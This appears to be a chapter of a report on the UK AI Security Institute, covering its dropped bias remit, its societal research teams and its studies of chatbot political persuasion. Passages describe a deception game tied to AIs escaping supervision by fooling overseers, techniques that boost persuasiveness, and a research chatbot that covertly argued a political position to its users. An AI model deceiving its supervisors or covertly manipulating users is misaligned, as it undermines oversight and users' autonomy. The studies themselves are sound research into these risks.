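One can defend the spokesperson by distinguishing priorities from permitted subjects, since bias went from a priority to merely a permitted subject during 2024. Kyle's statement is harder to defend, because it describes the result of that change as AISI's "essential remit". AISI had mostly stopped working on bias before the announcement, but removing it from the remit was still a loss. A low-priority subject can become a priority again under a new research director or after a scandal, and staff will find this much harder to achieve once a minister has publicly excluded it.

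### Where bias was supposed to go

Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias "in other places", and he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

The Challenge was a grant competition that predated AISI. DSIT opened it in 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and offered up to £400,000. DSIT's final report, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), puts the amount at over £465,000 for four projects, about 0.7% of the £66 million AISI gives as its budget for one year. The Challenge ended in March 2025, within five weeks of Kyle's statement, and the report announces no second round.

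The projects were worthwhile. Coefficient Systems, a small company, generated nearly identical CVs with different applicant names and had nine language models rank them 200 times for each of four jobs. One model favoured black candidates and tended to prefer women for a human resources post, but favoured Asian candidates and tended to prefer men for a software engineering post. Averaging across all jobs could have hidden these biases, because they partly cancel out.

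King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records, the model did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Women were also underrepresented in its training data. The team redesigned the model to perform consistently across long and short histories, and added clinical guidelines to counter the gender bias. In a workshop, clinicians agreed with the improved model in about 90% of test cases.

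The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in software that predicts how its students will do. The Alan Turing Institute studied a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. DSIT wrote that all four teams had detected some bias, but the Turing team's result was mixed, with no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world.

Three of the four teams worked on a specialised system for one sector. Only the CV study tested the kind of general-purpose model that AISI examines, using a method much like AISI's own career-advice demonstration. The study gives both sides a little support, because a small company can evidently do this research without secret information or being part of government, but it has no standing arrangement to test a model before release or to take its findings to the developer.

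AI assurance is the broader activity of measuring and evaluating AI systems and telling others how far they can trust them. The government's part is mainly to help private firms sell such checks. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market. It proposes a new profession with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap mentions bias as something that auditors can test for and that an international standard helps them measure, but the fund is for the risks of "high-capability AI systems".

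Most of the money seems to be committed already. In January 2026 the department awarded a £10.5 million contract to the National Physical Laboratory, which sets Britain's measurement standards, to run a Centre for AI Measurement until March 2030. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund. In the contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), DSIT asks for new testing tools and research on good practice "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", and does not mention bias. The centre could still develop good tests for bias, since measurement science applies to fairness too.

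The assurance work was still going in July 2026, when the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active. Ministers had said assurance would take on the bias work that AISI was giving up, but they then gave AISI a leading part in assurance. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, AISI and the measurement laboratory anchor the innovation and measurement side of the programme.

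Meanwhile the government had broken up the unit that knew most about bias, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It had founded the unit in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge through it. On 22 January 2025, three weeks before Kyle's speech, the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that other parts of DSIT would absorb its work. Staff who dealt with public sector AI would join the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services. The assurance staff would join a unit for AI opportunities, and the team that studied public attitudes would join one for digital inclusion. The stated aim was to place specialists close to the people promoting the use of AI.

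This could have worked, since advice on fairness is more useful while a team is building a system than afterwards. But by October ministers had difficulty saying where the work was. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told Parliament that the unit's key areas were now embedded in several teams, including the Government Digital Service. A day later Murray said that the unit, which had about 33 full-time-equivalent staff in early 2024, no longer existed as a distinct directorate, and that there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of the Government Digital Service.

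The July 2026 reorganisation divided responsibilities further. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that the government had centralised AI policy but moved the Government Digital Service to the culture department.

This decline began before Labour took office. The Next Web (2023) reported a former senior official's view that, even before AISI existed, the previous government had no political will to bring the centre's work into the public sector.

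Kyle's answer to Parliament was therefore accurate when he gave it, but misleading about how much work was under way. One of his two programmes was about to close, and the other was spending most of its new money on a different problem. He also left out the bodies best placed to work on bias in AISI's place, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data. Both advised the Challenge and told DSIT that they were continuing to work on AI. Unlike AISI, they can enforce the law on discrimination and data protection.

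### The case for a narrow institute

Those regulators give AISI a good reason to leave bias alone. They add to the founding document's argument for concentrating on work that nobody outside government can do, because AISI's specialists have less time for that work if they also study CV screening.

Kyle told the Munich conference that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public. This secrecy suits an organisation that works with defence scientists, but it would suit research on discrimination badly, because an applicant rejected by a biased system needs evidence they can show to an employer or a tribunal.

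There is also a political argument for the narrower scope. When Kyle said his scientists "are not politicians", he assumed that someone has to decide what counts as bias, and that this person should answer to voters. DSIT's own report on the Challenge gives him some support. A team has to define a fair outcome before it can test for unfairness, and there are several mathematical definitions to choose from. Some remedies that favour disadvantaged groups may also be unlawful positive discrimination. The Center for AI Policy criticised the narrower scope, but observed that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies and on ministers of whichever party is in power, so it has much to lose from a partisan dispute.

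The political argument is weaker than the one about expertise. AISI could measure a difference without ruling on whether it is unjust. For example, it could report how often a model recommends a diplomatic career to rich and poor teenagers and leave the judgement to Parliament, which has already defined unlawful discrimination in the Equality Act 2010. Dropping bias also does not keep AISI out of politics, because AISI continued its research on how chatbots change people's views on tax or immigration, which is at least as sensitive. Kyle also told Onwurah that the change matched "public expectations", while Birtwistle said that it was out of step with what the public wants. Neither Kyle's letter nor Birtwistle's statement, as Say reproduces it, cites a survey.

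A hospital model that misses cardiac arrests in patients with sparse medical records is both biased and unsafe, and separating the two problems does not help the patients. AISI would probably not have caught this fault even under its old remit, because it tests frontier models, not hospital software. A narrow remit for AISI is sensible if another body is funded to examine such systems. But the government narrowed the remit within the same few months that it dissolved its responsible technology unit and let its bias grants run out. This timing is the strongest part of Birtwistle's case.

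### Did ministers do it to please Washington?

The timing of the renaming looks suspicious. On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Two days later Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the name would change and quoted Kyle's statement that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Meyer wrote that Britain appeared to be "falling into lockstep" with President Trump, and Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) gave a similar interpretation.

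These reports infer a motive from the order of events and the similar language. None cites a document or an official to show that Washington asked for the change or that ministers made it with Washington in mind. The nearest thing to a denial came from a spokesperson for the Prime Minister, who said "This isn't about the US", according to BusinessCloud. But the spokesperson was talking about Britain's decision not to sign the Paris declaration. The official reason for not signing was that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister, added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

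There is better evidence of why ministers delayed a law that would have required companies to let the government test their models (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Anonymous Labour sources had told the Guardian that the delay was an attempt to please the Trump administration, and Onwurah said that her committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism was the reason. If the sources were right, ministers were adjusting AI policy to suit Washington in the same month as the renaming. That makes it more plausible that they changed AISI for the same reason, but doesn't show that they did.

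Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the change by itself. A new team shared with the Home Office and a research partnership with defence scientists usually take longer than three days to arrange. But ministers had known since November 2024 that Trump was returning to office, so they had plenty of time to anticipate what his administration would want. Britain also acted before the United States, whose institute kept its name until June. Some of what Kyle said, notably his warnings about losing control of AI, would not have pleased Vance.

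The choice of words is more suggestive of an American audience. Ministers said the institute would not work on freedom of speech or bias, although the department's 2023 list of societal impacts had not included freedom of speech. They had little reason to reassure British researchers that AISI would avoid a subject it had never been assigned, and more reason to reassure American conservatives, many of whom regarded work on misinformation as censorship. Britain and the United States did cooperate on wording at least once. Rachovitsa also reports that they later proposed a new name for the international network of institutes, which the other members rejected.

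Ministers probably wrote the announcement partly for an American audience. American pressure is much less likely to explain why AISI stopped working on bias, because the institute had been giving the subject less attention since early 2024, well before Trump's return to office.

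## Mid-2025: the Human Influence and Societal Resilience teams

On 6 May 2025, less than three months after ministers renamed it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a research agenda covering six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two concern AI's effects on people and institutions, and AISI described its work on societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025". AISI was expanding its research on society, although ministers had ruled out research on bias.

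The agenda presented all six domains as security work. According to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), Kyle said the agenda set out how AISI was "safeguarding our national security", and that the public would not have confidence in AI unless the government dealt with the risks.

### What each team set out to do

The Human Influence team starts from the premise that people are handing more of their decisions to AI systems. AISI worries that these systems may become able to manipulate people openly or steer them without their noticing, possibly in large groups at once. The team mostly runs laboratory experiments with human participants, but it also conducts surveys, such as the 2024 one on humanlike chatbots.

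In 2025 AISI planned to study persuasion by models that use voice and images as well as text, and to test models for theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else is thinking. It also planned to study whether long contact with a relationship-seeking chatbot changes what people want or do, and whether chatbot advice on health, relationships or careers improves users' wellbeing. For the Bletchley summit, it had tested career advice for bias.

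AISI illustrated the team's methods with a game in which a detective chats with another player, the target, and tries to work out the target's gender. The experimenters tell the target to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot designed to be as humanlike as possible can play either part, so repeated rounds show how well it passes for a person, misleads its opponent and reads their intentions. AISI called these behaviours "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". An AI system might escape supervision by fooling its supervisors, so the experiment is also useful to AISI's work on autonomous systems.

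The Societal Resilience team's problem was more basic. Nobody knew how organisations in critical sectors were using advanced AI or how fast they would adopt it. The team planned to build systems to collect and analyse large amounts of data on AI adoption, usage and incidents, according to *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, a job advertisement the AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025. The plan revived several proposals from the founding document of 2023. The team would develop remedies with outside experts and other parts of government, but only once it had evidence about the risks.

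The Cyber Misuse team makes a helpful comparison, because its work is closer to what most people expect of AISI.

| | Cyber Misuse | Human Influence | Societal Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Could a model help someone carry out a serious cyber-attack, and how much skill would they need? | How far can AI change what people believe, feel or do? | Where do people and organisations rely on AI, and what could go wrong on a large scale? |
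| Kind of evidence | More than 80 automated tests, plus probing by cyber specialists | Experiments with human participants, and surveys | Usage data, incident reports, interviews, case studies and field observation |
| Time needed | A few days for automated tests, and another week or two for expert probing | Often several weeks per study | Probably months or years, because trends appear only in repeated measurements |
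| Main audience | AI developers, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security agencies | AI developers and government departments | Ministers, regulators and organisations that run essential services |
| What a finding can change | The requests a model refuses, and how defenders prepare | How developers train chatbots to behave, and what they must tell users | Guidance, regulation and contingency plans |

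The times for cyber misuse and human influence come from AISI's 2024 figures for its tiers of testing. AISI gave no timetable for societal resilience, so that entry is an estimate. The teams' methods overlap more than the table shows. For example, the Cyber Misuse team planned experiments in which unskilled people attempt hacking tasks, some with an AI model and others with only the internet.

Cyber findings lead to decisions most directly. If AISI discovers a dangerous ability before a model's release, the developer can strengthen that model's safeguards. A finding about society may require action from dozens of organisations that did not ask for the research.

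### How AISI chooses its risks

AISI wrote that when it decides what to study, it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to solve it. The agenda lists these factors without scoring or otherwise assessing any subject against them.

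AISI seems to have worded its case for the two societal teams with these factors in mind. Someone who changes their mind about tax after talking to a chatbot hasn't suffered severe harm, so AISI stressed scale and warned that manipulation of large groups could create "large-scale social instability". It said less about why government should do this research when university psychologists run similar experiments. The best reason is probably that AISI can sometimes study models before their release and can take its results directly to developers and ministers.

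Societal resilience easily meets the condition about scale, because AISI defined the subject as the "large-scale and high-stakes" spread of AI. Its connection to the most advanced models is looser, because people can also rely too heavily on a mediocre system, which will make more mistakes. But the case for government involvement is stronger here than for human influence, because universities have no duty to keep the power grid running.

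Bias would probably have done badly on these criteria even if ministers had not excluded it, partly because older and simpler systems discriminate too. A December 2025 BBC News report, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, noted that AISI had also left the environmental effects of computing and possible job losses out of its review of AI trends. AISI said it concentrates on societal impacts closely linked to what AI can do, rather than more "diffuse" economic or environmental effects.

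AISI has not applied this distinction very strictly. Its research agenda includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, and in February 2026 it published a pilot study on AI and workers' productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. AISI seems to treat job losses as part of its remit only when there are enough of them to destabilise the economy.

Some research on fairness may also be able to resume. AISI wrote that the Societal Resilience team would focus on sectors where people are likely to encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". This describes a job applicant whose CV goes through an employer's software, or a defendant in a court that uses AI. The team could study such systems as long as it treated their errors as a reliability problem, but that might not reveal whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

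### Four priorities for societal resilience

The team chose its first subjects in *Navigating the uncharted*, which the AI Security Institute published in summer 2025. It looked for risks that current or near-term models make possible, that could do serious harm, and that the team could track and mitigate. The last condition is sensible for a new team, but it favours harms that leave data behind.

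The team settled on four priorities. Critical overreliance means depending on AI for decisions that keep essential services going, such as how to run an energy grid or telecoms network, where a failure could cause accidents or widespread breakdowns. Emotional dependence concerns humanlike chatbots, particularly companion apps, which may leave young or vulnerable users open to manipulation. Fraud and crime covers scams that AI makes more convincing and lets criminals run faster and on a larger scale. Financial instability could arise if AI agents in the markets react to one another's decisions and turn a fall in prices into a crash.

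The Human Influence team already studied emotional attachment, and the Criminal Misuse team already studied fraud. AISI did not explain how the teams would divide these subjects, but they seem to differ in the evidence they collect. An experiment can show whether a chatbot creates attachment in volunteers. The Societal Resilience team would want to know how many people in Britain use companion apps, who they are and how many come to harm.

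It planned to map where people use frontier AI, including uses that employers have not approved or developers did not expect. It would then identify the groups and systems most at risk, develop ways to monitor them, and test possible remedies.

### Critical overreliance, from threat to remedy

One possible threat is that staff at an essential service will trust a model's wrong answer when the service can no longer run without the model. Researchers can't measure this danger directly before something fails, so they need an indicator, something they can count now that should rise as the danger grows.

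Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried using companies' annual reports as data in *The AI Risk Observatory*, which AISI's Societal Resilience team sponsored. British law requires the companies to describe their principal risks in these reports. Jaworski and Sutton searched 9,821 reports, published by 1,362 UK listed companies between 2020 and early 2026, for terms related to AI. A language model labelled each of the 24,189 passages they found by whether the company was describing its own use of AI, a risk from AI, its AI supplier, or something else. The model then rated how specific the passages on use, risks and suppliers were.

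The share of reports that mention a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Most of these mentions were vague. Jaworski and Sutton classed only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as substantive disclosure, meaning the company described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. This may slightly understate how many reports contained such disclosure, because they rated each report by its most common type of passage. A report with one detailed warning and several vague ones would not count.

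The reports are less convincing as a measure of dependence on AI. The share that mention the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8% to 45.2%, but in a check of 474 passages, only 57% of those the model had labelled as company use were labelled correctly. Energy companies disclosed AI risks less often than most other sectors, which could mean they depend less on AI or only that they write less about it. The study misses public hospitals and unlisted utilities because they don't publish reports of this kind.

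The information on suppliers may be more useful. Companies that name their AI provider tend to name one of a few large ones, most often Microsoft. If many essential services depend on the same provider, a single fault could disrupt all of them.

Only seven of the reports described harm that AI had already caused, so researchers need other evidence of actual failures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to screen reports of AI incidents. The model must select cases in which people followed AI advice without checking it or stopped paying attention because they trusted the automation, and exclude scams and purely technical faults. Counting these cases would show where overreliance has already done damage, but only if somebody noticed and reported it.

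*The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper from July 2026, offers a possible remedy, though not one from AISI. Organisations would rank the AI systems they depend on by how critical each one is and how easily it could be replaced. They would also decide in advance what to fall back on and limit their dependence on any one provider. For example, if a grid operator uses AI to forecast demand, losing the model is a minor problem as long as the operator's engineers can still make forecasts without it. If those engineers have all retired, the operator should rank the model near the top of the list and train new engineers to make the forecasts themselves.

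A fallback only helps if someone notices that it is needed, and an AI system can get worse gradually without visibly breaking down. A person checking the system's output could catch this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes human oversight among its examples of resilience measures. But people who rely too heavily on a system stop checking its output. The report describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

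### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 to pay outside researchers for work on its priorities. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists four areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The first three mainly concern making AI systems themselves safer, so societal research had to compete with more technical work for money. DSIT justified the fund, like the earlier grants, as a way to build public trust and speed up adoption.

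The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offered universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world between £50,000 and £200,000 for research that would not happen without the grant. Shortlisted applicants revised their proposals with a member of AISI's staff. This gave AISI more influence over the projects than it had over those funded by the earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants, for which outside reviewers had narrowed down the applications.

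The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported more than a hundred applications in the first three months. The institute also revised the fund's priorities to match the May agenda more closely and switched to monthly payments to help smaller organisations with cash flow.

The fund was open only briefly and closed to applications on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. The Societal Resilience team invited people to apply at the end of its account of its four priorities. In *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's index of its posts, that account appears between posts dated 17 July and 7 August. Its readers therefore had about two weeks at most to apply, although the revised list of priorities had been available since about June.

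There is no public record of how much of the money went to societal resilience. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund but names no recipients. At least two projects supported by AISI fit the team's priorities, but it is unclear whether the Challenge Fund paid for either. One is Jaworski and Sutton's study of annual reports.

The other is a study of AI companions at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, which Abeba Birhane leads. According to *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025), the researchers are examining whether companion apps use deceptive design, how their conversations keep users engaged and encourage emotional dependence, and what the apps do with users' data. They expected to report in 2026. Privacy is not one of the six domains in AISI's 2025 agenda, so AISI was paying outsiders to study a subject its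 own teams had mostly stopped studying.

### One team or two?

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a research engineer to join its "Societal Impacts team", with a deadline of 21 June. *Research Engineer* described a team that studies how AI could enable crime, undermine trust in information, harm psychological wellbeing and help people carry out social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving up money, secrets or access. One sample project was an experiment in which people and AI systems talk and play a game, much like the Human Influence team's work. Another was to collect and analyse publicly available AI agents, which is closer to the Societal Resilience team's work. The two teams might therefore seem to have merged.

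Other evidence suggests that they had not. In early 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was already advertising for researchers to join a Societal Impacts team. That spring it also advertised for the Societal Resilience team, led by Christopher Summerfield, the Societal Impacts Research Director. In 2026 AISI was still recruiting separately for Human Influence, with a deadline of 1 June. In its list of publications, it used the Societal Resilience label on 26 March 2026 and the Human Influence label on 8 June.

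"Societal Impacts" is most likely an umbrella name for both teams. AISI has not confirmed this publicly, and it could have reorganised the teams after June without announcing it.

Their current leadership is not public either. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) still listed Summerfield as a contributor that December, but AISI did not say who did what, and it named no leader in the 2026 advertisement. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, attributed the human influence research to "my team", which could mean that she leads the team or only that she belongs to it.

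AISI does not publish the size of either team. In job advertisements for the teams, it offered salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 in both 2025 and 2026. Almost half of the £145,000 offered in 2026 was an allowance for technical skills, added to the basic civil service salary.

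## Experiments on political persuasion, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and June 2026, the Human Influence team and its university partners published three large studies of how chatbots affect people's political beliefs. Chatbots informed people about as well as a search engine did, and chatbots instructed to persuade changed people's views more than champion debaters did. The best evidence on how much of this would happen in a real campaign comes from an experiment that American academics published in November 2026.

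### Do chatbots misinform voters?

Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently, so people who use one to research an election might end up believing more falsehoods. To estimate how many people do this research, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024 (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks.

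The team described this as information relevant to people's electoral choice. But the survey question covered "UK current affairs or political issues", so some of these people may have asked about things irrelevant to their vote. When asked which sources they had used to follow politics, only 9% chose chatbots, while 54% chose television.

The team then ran a trial with 1,147 people, who rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used an internet search engine. Ratings on the two topics a person had not researched showed how much their answers would have changed anyway.

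Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, whether they used a chatbot or search. On the scale of the team's statistical model, research improved knowledge by 0.26, and the chatbot and search groups differed by 0.02, with a plausible range of -0.09 to 0.13. The team had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The range is wider than that, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either tool, but it makes serious harm from chatbots unlikely. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

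In a further trial with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed how much people learned, which is surprising because similar instructions to persuade worked well in AISI's other studies. The team measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate, which may explain the result. A chatbot that argues for a random side will push some people towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out.

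*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary AISI published alongside the paper, concluded that widespread worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for people who look things up with an ordinary chatbot. But the trials covered only one country, four issues and short sessions, and the team did not test any model known for a strong political slant. Many search engines also now show an AI-written summary above their results, which makes the comparison between chatbots and search less clear.

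### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues set out to measure how much a model's size and cheap adjustments to it each contribute to its persuasiveness. If persuasiveness depended mainly on size, only a few rich companies and governments could have the most persuasive AI, whereas if it depended on cheap adjustments, a small group of extremists with a laptop might come close.

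The team ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. As in the contest with debaters, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the team compared them with a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

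Model size is hard to study by itself because developers train their large commercial models differently from small ones. The team therefore took open models (ones anyone can download and modify) of very different sizes and gave them all the same extra training in ordinary conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the figure was 1.6 points.

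Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data. The team used it in two ways to try to make models more persuasive. One was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which had no reliable effect. The other used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect.

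This second method increased the open models' effect by 2.3 points. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A group with little money could copy this, and a commercial developer's safeguards would not stop it. But the method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models' effect, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

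The first finding of AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* is that "post-training matters more than model scale". For commercial models, this finding relies heavily on a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, whereas the team's estimates imply that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI had evidently changed something important, but the researchers couldn't see what. The team's own method added less persuasiveness to commercial models than a tenfold increase in computing power would be expected to add.

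Personalisation had the smallest effect, though it has worried people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns. In some conversations, the team gave the model the participant's starting view and their reasons for it. In others, the team also used details such as age, gender and party when training a model or choosing its replies. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

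The instructions in the prompt had a larger effect. The team randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion had smaller effects than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out and listens without judging them.

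The amount of information seems to be the common factor. Prompts and training methods that made a model produce more factual claims also tended to make it more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

More of these claims were also wrong. The team used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% when it was told to supply facts. Having the second model choose replies also lowered accuracy slightly, while training on past conversations raised accuracy without adding to persuasion.

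The study provides evidence against the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. When the team told one large model to make up information, the model made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. AISI suggests that errors are a by-product of producing many claims, because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

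Some positions may have few true facts to support them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Models that were free to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. When the researchers told them to give only accurate information, they became much less able to promote conspiracies. Requiring accuracy probably does little to weaken arguments about tax policy, where both sides have plenty of true things to say, but it weakens arguments for false positions much more.

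### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

The *Science* paper suggested that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce facts so quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues, largely the same group, then tested this in the study that pitted AI against elite debaters. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four preregistered experiments, and made an effort to recruit opponents who might beat the AI.

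The researchers began with ordinary people recruited online. To find people with a natural talent for persuasion, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten policy positions, had three weeks' notice, and received pay for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

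| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These averages could have hidden a few exceptional people, so the team also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. Nobody's effect exceeded the AI average once the team had allowed for chance.

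For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could learn from the AI as chess players have learned from the programs that beat them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. In an analysis that combined both experiments, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after.

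Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked much better. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated gap of zero (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6 points). The AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

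At equal speed and length, AI argued about as well as some of the world's best debaters after they had trained against it. Its remaining advantage came from producing more text. The test changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which matters more. If length does, AI may lose much of its advantage in political text messages, because few people will read 300 words at a time.

The experimental rules may also have favored the AI. To keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, the team disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner would have prepared answers ready to paste, which would narrow the gap in the respect that seems to matter most. The participants and persuaders were also strangers who communicated only in text, and the team didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

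The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The team had Claude describe the concrete results of a donation, because earlier research had found that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act.

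Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is easy, so the result may not extend to a monthly direct debit. It does show that AI can influence people's behaviour as well as their answers on a rating scale.

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The team also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus, and their earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much of it they donated. A campaign that used AI a few months before an election would therefore keep only a small part of its gains.

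### Would it work in an election?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, a distinction drawn from the political scientist John Zaller. AISI's experiments measured only acceptance.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot began to argue discreetly against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Whether users received these arguments therefore depended largely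 on what they happened to discuss. The other two groups kept an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in AISI's studies.

The researchers picked basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and partly because it comes up naturally in conversations about work, money or AI. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once.

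Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, the covert chatbot would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21.

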